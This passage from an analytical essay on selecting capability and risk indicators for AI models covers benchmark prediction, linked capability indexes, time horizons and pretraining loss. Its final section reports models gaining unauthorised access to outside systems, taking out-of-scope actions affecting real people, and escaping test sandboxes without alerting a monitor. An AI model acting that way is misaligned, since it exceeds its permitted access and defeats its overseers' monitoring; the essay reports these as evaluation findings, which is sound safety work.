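| S-shaped curve | 1.84 | 2.21 |

The three shapes that use compute rank in the opposite order by error in the next period from their order in the fitting period. The differences are small, and flexible shapes should be expected to fit old data better. But an evaluator who picked the shape with the lowest error in the fitting period would have picked the worst of the three for the next one.

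### Predicting a new release from a few of its own scores

BenchPress, a tool built by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones. They tested it on 27 new releases, from the reasoning models that followed DeepSeek-R1 up to GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only on models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

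As in the researchers' test of five selected benchmarks, each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error, and this lowers the median more as the number of revealed scores grows. If a model has n scores and k of them are revealed, the reported median is roughly the error at position

(n/2 − k) / (n − k)

when the errors on the hidden scores are ranked from smallest to largest. The models in the full table have 31 scores on average. With n = 30, the reported median is the 48th percentile of the hidden errors when one score is revealed, the 40th when five are, and only the 25th when ten are. On that reckoning, only about a quarter of the actual predictions for such a model would be within the reported median for ten scores.

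If revealing more scores didn't improve the predictions, and the hidden errors were always spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, the reported median would still fall from 9.7 with one revealed score to 8.0 with five and 5.0 with ten. The actual drop from one to five is much steeper, so those extra scores almost certainly helped. Much of the further drop from five to ten could come from the way the errors are counted.

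The test also left out hidden scores that BenchPress could not predict, presumably including those on benchmarks on which no earlier model had been scored. New benchmarks are often created because the old ones no longer separate the best models, so these omissions may matter. Although BenchPress was fitted only on earlier models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had chosen its design, including the use of two factors, using a table that included the later ones.

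A more important limitation for choosing metrics is that the revealed scores were chosen at random, instead of coming from the five benchmarks the researchers had selected as the best small set. The test therefore shows that a few scores from a new model help predict its others, but not that a set chosen on older models is still better than a random set on newer ones.

The age of the models used for fitting also matters. In another experiment, the researchers revealed three scores for each model in the newest third and used BenchPress to predict the rest. BenchPress did significantly better when fitted on the middle third of the models than on the oldest third. Its predictions got worse when the researchers removed the models whose scores most closely tracked those of the model being predicted, but removing all models from the same developer had no clear effect. This suggests that a recent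 model with a similar pattern of scores is more useful than an older model from the same developer.

### From weaker models to stronger ones

Newer models are usually stronger, so predicting strong models from weak ones isolates one part of the change between generations. When Bowyer and colleagues predicted the strongest 30% of models from a tenth of a benchmark's questions, they also compared methods other than mRMR, and tried source models from the weakest 70% as well as the weakest 50%. The typical errors, in points, were:

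| Method | Models like the source models | Strongest, from the weakest 70% | Strongest, from the weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with kernel ridge | 2.31 | 8.51 | 11.18 |
| Clustering on estimated question difficulty | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 |
| Clustering on models' answers | 4.88 | 10.11 | 11.69 |
| Average of random questions | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 |
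| Augmented inverse-propensity weighting | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.57 |

On stronger models, every method that chose its questions did worse than a random sample, including those that had done best on familiar models.

The regression methods seem to have failed by erring consistently in one direction. When errors are normally distributed around zero, the average absolute error is about 0.80 times the root mean square error. The ratio for mRMR was 0.80 on similar models, but 0.93 on the strongest models when the source models came from the weakest 50%. This suggests that most predictions missed by a similar amount. The natural explanation is that the regression was fitted to the relationship between weak models' answers and their full scores, so its predictions for strong models were too close to the weak models' scores.

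Clustering on models' answers probably failed for a different reason. Weak models get most hard questions wrong, so those questions look alike and fall into a few large clusters, each represented by a single question. A strong model's estimated score then depends heavily on its answers to those few representative questions. The ratio here was 0.77, which fits scattered errors better than a consistent underestimate.

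Augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW), the last method in the table, starts from the new model's average on a random sample of questions and corrects for the sample being unusually easy or hard. With n questions sampled out of N, the estimate is

average on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on the other questions − predicted average on the sample).

The predictions come from a regression that is fitted to the new model's answers on the sampled questions and uses the old models' answers to each question as inputs. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the new model gets 80 out of a random 100 right. The regression predicts an average of 80% on those 100 and 75% on the other 900, because old models similar to the new one did worse on the other 900. The estimate for the full benchmark is 80 + 0.9 × (75 − 80) = 75.5%.

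The method held up because it doesn't depend on the old models to predict the new model's level of ability correctly. If the regression were 10 points too low on every question, both predicted averages would fall by 10 points, so the difference between them and the final estimate would stay the same. If the old models' answers were useless for prediction, the regression would predict roughly the same result for every question, and the correction would vanish, leaving the plain sample average. That average is unbiased however strong the new model is, because the questions are sampled at random.

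AIPW reduced the error of the plain average by 15% when the evaluated models were similar to the source models, but by only 6% when the sources came from the weakest 50% of models and the evaluated models were the strongest. The two methods' margins of error overlap for the strongest models. When old models fail most of the hard questions, their results give little information about which of those questions a much stronger model will solve.

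AIPW came from *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. It found that randomly sampling questions and fitting a regression beat most existing methods, which casts doubt on the need for careful selection. Bowyer and colleagues disagree about selection, since their selected questions did better on familiar models. But both studies found that predictions are much less accurate for stronger models, and Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that few methods beat a simple average there.

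Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that AIPW consistently beat the sample average even on stronger models, though by modest amounts that depended on how similar the models were. Their result agrees well with the figures above but does not independently confirm them, because Bowyer and colleagues used leaderboard data that Zhang's team had prepared.

An evaluator could use the same calculation for a target outside the benchmark, such as how many of a new model's patches maintainers would merge. Maintainers would review a random sample of the patches, and the evaluator would use automated test results to correct for the sample's difficulty. The evaluator would have to pay for some review of every new model, but the method works even if passing a test no longer means what it did for older models.

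### Forecasting the best models' scores

Nobody can sample answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared ways to forecast future models' benchmark scores by backtesting them, which means making each forecast from past data and checking it against later results. They used 38 models and the same six benchmarks as the boundary study, divided the models into four groups by release date, and tested on each group after the first.

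Their first backtest assumed that some measurements of the new model were already available. They predicted its score on one benchmark from each of four indicators, using an S-shaped curve fitted to earlier models. The best indicator was the first principal component of the other five benchmarks, with a typical error of 6.8 points. The error was 8.0 points for Elo, a rating based on people's choices between pairs of models' answers, 10.2 for training compute, and 14.6 for release date.

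This test is fairly strong evidence that a general capability score keeps its predictive value for somewhat newer models. The principal component excluded the target benchmark, and its weights came only from models available at the time, so the test avoided two common kinds of data leakage.

The second backtest was a real forecast, starting from only the release date or training compute. The direct route fitted an S-shaped curve from that input to the benchmark score. The other routes first predicted a capability measure with a straight line and then converted it to a score:

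capability = c × input + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × capability + b))

The typical errors for the best models in each test group were, in points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a good predictor only when used through an intermediate measure. Adding an intermediate measure didn't always help, though, and predicting from compute through Elo gave the worst result. Few models were the best of their time, so small differences in the table mean little. Some test periods also lasted only two months, so the backtests are a weak guide to errors a year ahead.

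The researchers then forecast results for January 2026 on three benchmarks for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools. They used the route through Elo, although it had come second, because leading models almost always have an Elo rating but often lack scores on the same set of benchmarks. They made one set of forecasts for a simple common set-up and another for the best publicly reported set-ups:

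| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best public set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is expert level) | 0.73 | – |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 81%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high, and the median forecast in the survey Epoch AI analysed, 88%, was 7 points too high. The best score in December 2024 was 62%, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, so a forecast of no change would have been 19 points too low. The comparison is approximate because rules for valid scores differ. The survey, for example, excluded results that took the best of several attempts.

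Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for models that improve their answers by reasoning for longer. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was instead too high. One possible reason is that their curve assumed a maximum score of 100%. If some tasks are flawed or nearly impossible, the real maximum is lower and scores level off sooner than the curve predicts.

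The 54% forecast was for a fixed simple set-up, so it can't be checked against the best reported score. Checking it would require running that set-up on the newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one, a larger gap than the year's progress in the best score.

Epoch AI reports that forecasters in the same survey underestimated progress on Cybench, partly because many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw attention to dangerous abilities. This survey result doesn't test the 66% forecast, but it shows that forecasting a published score also involves guessing what developers will publish.

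A forecast may also land within 6 points partly by luck. The researchers' 95% interval for when the best set-ups would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. Their 95% interval for reaching expert level on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Which kinds of transfer have been shown

The strongest evidence is that a new model's scores on some benchmarks can predict its scores on others, once evaluators can test the model. BenchPress and the backtests with a principal component both showed this, using different methods. The relation between compute and the best scores also held on most benchmarks in the newer leaderboard, but mainly for open models within a familiar range. One forecast of the best SWE-bench Verified score, made about a year ahead, was reasonably close, which is encouraging but is only one case.

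How well a prediction rule transfers from weaker to stronger models depends on what it has learned. Methods that learned to combine answers to particular questions did badly, while a single S-shaped curve predicting a score from general capability did fairly well on newer models. The question-selection test also had a larger gap between the source models and the models it predicted, so the choice of rule may not explain all of the difference. Still, a curve with two fitted numbers can fit fewer of the peculiarities of weak models, so it makes sense to include one among the candidates.

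None of these studies directly tests an evaluator's choice of metrics, which would mean ranking candidates on one generation of models, picking a few, and checking whether they still beat the rejected ones on the next. Their targets were also all benchmark scores, so even the successful tests don't show that a metric keeps predicting useful work or harmful behaviour. METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions does use a target related to useful work, but it covers only five models and doesn't establish whether the relation changed.

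## Choosing indicators of capability as benchmarks saturate

Metric A went wrong because its scores could not rise above 35, and every fixed test of capability has such a ceiling. Evaluators respond by combining old and new tests into one scale, or by looking for a measure without a ceiling. Both approaches rely on assumptions that a new training method can make false.

### Where a test gives information

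Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between a model's ability and its score with a logistic curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Much weaker models all score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%, so scores barely differ within either group.

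At a score of p, a small rise in capability raises the score by α p(1 − p) times as much. With a slope of 1, a rise of 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points at a score of 50%, half a point at 95% and a tenth of a point at 99%. Random error also shrinks near the ceiling, but not as fast. For n questions of similar difficulty, the standard error of the estimated capability is

1 / (α √(n p(1 − p))).

With 500 questions and a slope of 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.09 for a model that scores 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%. An evaluator would need about 25 times as many questions to measure a model that scores 99% as precisely as one that scores 50%.

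The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, 1,000 questions of similar difficulty are very sensitive within a narrow range of ability, while 1,000 questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range less precisely. On a logistic curve with slope α, scores rise from 5% to 95% as capability increases by 5.9/α. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year on their scale. At that rate, scores on a benchmark with a slope of 5 would take about two years to rise that far, which fits Epoch AI's figure of one to three years for a typical benchmark to saturate.

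The ceiling is often below 100%. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. To convert these scores into capability, an evaluator can apply the transformation that Kearns used, with the test's ceiling in place of 100%. The results depend on the assumed ceiling:

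| Assumed ceiling | Rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 3.2 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 0.39 |

The ceiling has a modest effect on the first step but more than doubles the second. Raising the ceiling from 93% to 94% would cut the second step from 0.92 to 0.75. So flawed questions most affect the scores closest to the ceiling, which belong to the newest models.

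A saturated test may still provide information that is not reflected in its scores. If two models each solve 98% of the tasks, transcripts of their work could show that one needs far fewer steps or corrects more of its own mistakes.

### Linking tests from different eras

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the logistic curve to join many tests into one scale, so that new tests can take over when old ones saturate. It relies on models that have taken both. Suppose there are three models and two tests:

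| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| Late | – | 50% |

For simplicity, let both tests have a slope of 2 and the old test have a difficulty of 0. The early model scores 50% on the old test, so its capability is 0. The middle model's 88% on the old test corresponds to log[0.88 / 0.12] = 2, so its capability is 1. Its 12% on the new test corresponds to −2, which puts its capability 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 2. The late model scores 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 2.

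The early and late models have no test in common, yet they are 2 units apart on the scale. Neither test alone could have measured that gap well, because the early model would score only about 2% on the new test and the late model about 98% on the old one.

With real data, the slopes are also unknown. Ho and colleagues estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together by minimising the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty on large values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI says the current version uses 41 benchmarks.

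The formula alone doesn't fix the scale. The predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty increases by the same amount, or if the capabilities and difficulties double while the slopes halve. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's published index rescales the results to more convenient numbers, such as 147 for OpenAI's o3.

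Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them, so most of their scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

### What linking assumes

Each benchmark has a single difficulty and slope in the formula. This assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the same score stands for the same capability whoever built the model and whenever they built it:

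expected score given capability and generation = expected score given capability

Concept shift breaks this assumption, for example when developers start training on material that resembles a test.

Such a failure can also distort the capability estimates for models that never took the affected test. Suppose the middle model scored 88% on the old test because its developer had trained it on similar questions, and would otherwise have scored 73%. Without the training, its capability would be 0.5, and the new test's difficulty and the late model's capability would both be 1.5. The training therefore raises the estimate for the late model by a third, from 1.5 to 2.

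Having many models scored on both tests helps if their deviations from the curve are unrelated, because they will partly cancel. It doesn't help if most developers trained for the same test at the same time. Errors in the same direction also build up faster over a long chain of tests. With four links that each have an error of 0.1, the total error is typically 0.2 if the errors are independent, but 0.4 if they all go in the same direction.

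Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests that uneven training has affected the pace of the index. Epoch fitted eight kinds of trend to each of four capability scales and used walk-forward validation to test how well they predicted the next six months. On ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics scale, the best trend was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth scale, built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

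WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this kind of task in recent training. The three scales that showed faster progress mostly measure programming and mathematics. These subjects suit reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up. But the WeirdML result is weak evidence by itself, because the scale has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

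A regulator might want to use the index as an early warning of faster progress. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed, so a signal from the index would justify little more than a closer look.

### Specialised models

A single capability number also leaves out developers' different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. The fit was otherwise good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predicted scores explained 81% of the variance on average, though the researchers had also used most of these scores for fitting.

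Epoch AI has since added separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in most generations, Claude models have scored higher on the software index than on the general one. Their shortfall in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

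To avoid very noisy results, Epoch AI publishes a domain score only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain. The rule is sensible for anyone choosing capability metrics, because scores outside this range are weak evidence of how strong a model is.

Epoch rescales each domain index to match the general index, so the domain indexes compare models' relative strengths but can't show whether the whole field is improving faster at mathematics than at coding. Comparing growth rates between domains requires a scale whose units have meaning outside the index.

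Ho and colleagues would like someone to build a version with more than one capability number, but this would need more overlap between tests. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would give it about twice the weight. The same applies to near-duplicate tests from different sources.

Many of the index's scores come from outside sources, so differences in test set-up are a further problem. One such difference is the scaffold, the software that gives an AI agent its tools and instructions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch analysis in which changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. With a slope of 5, a 15-point change from 55% to 70% corresponds to 0.13 units of capability, or nearly three months of progress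 at the frontier.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids linking by grading tasks according to how long they take people. METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks, records their times, and measures how often a model succeeds at each task. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This can be written as

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

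where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as Ho's, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. Because the difficulty comes from people, METR doesn't need the same models to take old and new tests, and a horizon of two hours has a meaning that an index score of 150 lacks.

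The meaning of a model's horizon depends on the chosen success rate, though. If the horizon at 50% success is h, the horizon at 80% is h divided by 4^(1/β). When β is 1, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to just under seven hours at 80%.

The two scales mostly agree. Ho and colleagues used 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability estimates. The line explained 85% of the variance among the remaining models. For the 18 individual benchmarks that shared at least five models with METR's data, the median was 62%. But Ho and colleagues split the models at random, so the result may not hold for later models.

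METR's method replaces measurement invariance with the assumption that an hour of human time represents the same kind of difficulty on every task. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's short tasks tend to be easy and need little specialised knowledge, while the long ones tend to be harder problems, such as machine-learning code. A model might therefore get a longer horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at sustaining work over many hours.

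Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are also too artificial. All of them can be scored automatically, none involves working with others, and they rarely penalize mistakes or require using a limited resource sparingly. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones, and its own comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions shows that automatic scoring can have a large effect. The artificiality of the tasks matters most when a horizon is read as the length of job that a model could take over at work. It matters less when horizons are used to compare successive models, unless newer models gain more on artificial tasks than on real ones.

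*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how AI performs on research tasks inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. The evidence is limited to a short period at one company, but it comes from actual work.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which time horizons based on automatic marking leave out.

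To estimate a model's time horizon well, METR needs tasks that are too long for the model as well as tasks it can do. If the horizon is 27 hours, the tasks that are too long take a skilled person most of a week or longer, so timing people on them is slow and expensive. Without enough of these tasks, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model succeeds at 80% of them. Its horizon is 32 hours if β is 1 but 81 hours if β is 0.6. A handful of tasks near the limit is not enough to distinguish these values of β very well, so time horizons also become unreliable when they approach the length of the longest available tasks.

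### A measure without tasks

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) that developers should share figures on how well their base models predict text. This measure does not need harder and harder tasks. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and developers then use RL and other methods to turn it into an assistant.

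The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss or cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. The evaluator gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for "really" and "like". The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and it is lower when the model's predictions are better. If the probabilities for the three words after "I" were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77.

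OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. A later model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Pachocki argues for using loss mainly because it can cover the whole period from GPT-2 onward. Most modern benchmarks would make little sense to run on GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's time. He also argues that hard-to-predict abilities originate in pretraining and that later training mostly draws them out. He expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only after meeting a specific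 milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

However, he says that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Lower loss can therefore indicate that a model is stronger without showing which abilities it has.

Loss also has a limit, much like MMLU's ceiling. It can't reach zero because some text is inherently unpredictable, but nobody knows how low it can go. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.50, and 44% if the floor is 0.60. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equal steps in loss won't represent equal steps in capability.

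### Same loss, different capability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that a limit based on it would miss what models gain from RL. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* report the figures he used for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of ECI:

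| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at that rate. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scores 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

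Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set only a lower bound on capability. Pachocki had already conceded part of this, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in written steps) greatly increases capability without reducing loss. They disagree more about how useful a limit on loss would be when developers can keep improving models in other ways.

OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan on this point. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Loss began falling quickly again with GPT-5.3, and capability also rose.

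Most of the agreement between loss and capability could come from both improving over time, so the most informative cases are those where one of them didn't change. In these cases, capability rose while loss stayed flat. This doesn't show that pretraining is unimportant, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and a stronger base model may also gain more from the same RL.

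Kaplan's use of ECI may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the index leans towards mathematics and programming, where RL works best. If o3's advantage over GPT-4o is smaller on tasks that are hard to check, loss would understate the difference less on those tasks. But the index would have to be very unrepresentative for a 22-point gap to disappear.

Patel and colleagues (2026) ranked reasoning models using token-level measures other than loss and obtained a rank correlation of 0.81 with performance, compared with 0.36 for loss. Pachocki, by contrast, follows one company's base models over time, before they receive any training in reasoning. The low figure for loss therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's trend, but it is a reason not to use loss to choose among finished reasoning models.

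### Comparing developers, and gaming the measure

Two developers can report different losses for equally good predictions because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a text of 1,000 bytes becomes 250 tokens in one model and 200 in another, and the average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. The total loss is 200 for both. Dividing the total by the number of bytes and by ln 2 gives 0.29 bits per byte for both models.

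Even bits per byte are comparable only on the same test data. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so Kaplan compares the shapes of their curves, not their heights. Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's tokenizer, ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with permission and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily create a common dataset for all the leading developers. The dataset would have to stay secret, because a developer could lower its loss by training on the test text.

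Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI uses code because it is the best guide to the company's current progress, but Pachocki notes that the same data would be a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on different material. A change in training data can therefore break measurement invariance for loss too.

Developers have an incentive to train on material that resembles the tests when a measure is used for a public leaderboard, but they would want their models to look weak if it were used to enforce a limit on capability. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter because it would assign zero probability to the correct token. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones, such as changing the training objective or training on data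 that worsens predictions of ordinary text, would be harder to identify and might have legitimate purposes. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see what it can do.

A limit based on ECI would create the same incentive, since a developer could deliberately train a model to fail some tests. But a model that fails at coding is also less useful to customers, whereas a higher loss for a base model that nobody outside the company uses has no commercial cost.

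### Choosing among them

The candidates compare as follows:

| Indicator | Range | Comparison across developers | New training methods | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark | Usually one to three years | Good if one operator uses one set-up | Reflects gains on similar tasks | Easy, by training on similar questions |
| ECI | Long, if enough models take both old and new tests | Wide coverage but mixed set-ups | Reflects gains mainly in mathematics and coding | Harder, because it combines many tests |
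| Time horizon | Up to the longest tasks with reliable human times | Good when METR runs every model | Reflects gains on software tasks with checkable answers | Possible, by training on similar tasks |
| Pretraining loss | Very long, with an unknown floor | Needs common data and bits per byte | Misses most gains from RL | Easy to worsen on purpose, without an audit |

For a buyer comparing current models, one or two recent benchmarks close to the intended work are more useful than a scale that covers many years, provided that the same operator tests all the candidates and none scores near the floor or ceiling. For tracking the field over several years, ECI is the most practical choice because it covers many developers and uses existing scores. Time horizons can serve as a check on it, since they don't depend on the links between benchmarks that ECI relies on.

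Loss is most useful to someone with access to a developer's internal data, because it is available before the later stages of training and could indicate early that the next generation will start from a stronger base. These scales are not suited to setting a threshold for dangerous behaviour, since none of them measures what a model tends to do.

Tracking both loss and ECI can also show where progress is coming from. If ECI rises while loss stays flat, as happened between GPT-4o and o3, the gains are coming from later training or from more reasoning, and rules based on past pretraining trends will miss them. If loss falls while ECI hardly moves, the tests may be close to saturation, or the developer may not yet have drawn out what the new base model can do. A few newer, harder tests would help distinguish these explanations.

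The linked scales will last only if someone keeps running old and new tests on the same models. Developers have already stopped reporting MMLU. An evaluator can keep the scales linked by running each new benchmark on some older models while they are still available, choosing models that come from several developers and score between 5% and 95% on both tests.

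## Choosing indicators of risk

To measure how often a model does something it shouldn't, an evaluator needs indicators other than capability indexes and loss curves. The methods for choosing them are the same in principle, but past models provide much less information about risk than about capability because serious harm is rare. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Missing a dangerous model is usually far worse than delaying a safe one.

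### Rare events

Suppose none of an evaluator's twelve past models has caused a serious incident. The incident count is then zero for every model, and its correlation with any metric is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If one model did cause an incident, the evaluator could look for metrics that rank that model as the most dangerous. But a metric unrelated to risk has a one in twelve chance of doing this, and with 20 independent metrics of this kind, there is an 82% chance that at least one does.

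Because serious harm is so rare, evaluators mostly study milder events that happen more often, such as a model using a password it wasn't given. They have to assume that the models that do such things most often are also the most likely to cause serious harm, and nobody can test that assumption properly with so few cases of serious harm.

An evaluator can also look for the event itself and find nothing. If it happens with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

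p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs still allow a rate of about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs. Even 3,000 clean runs allow a rate of 0.1%, which would mean a thousand events in a million uses.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). This is evidence against frequent sabotage, but it can't exclude a rate below about 3/n, where n is the number of trials.

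The rule also gives too low a limit when runs resemble one another. If the 300 runs are 20 variations on each of 15 scenarios, and outcomes within a scenario correlate at 0.5, they carry as much information as about 29 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1% to 10%. With no events, the evaluator can't estimate that correlation from the data and has to guess it.

The evaluator may also miss some events. If a monitor catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(sn). Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

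The share that a monitor catches can also change between generations. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the most weakly protected sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

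Finally, a limit of 3/n applies only to the situations tested. In separate AISI cybersecurity tests with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The search above found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. The two figures cover different models and count somewhat different things, but the gap is so large that a limit estimated in one setting shouldn't be applied to another.

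### Unequal costs

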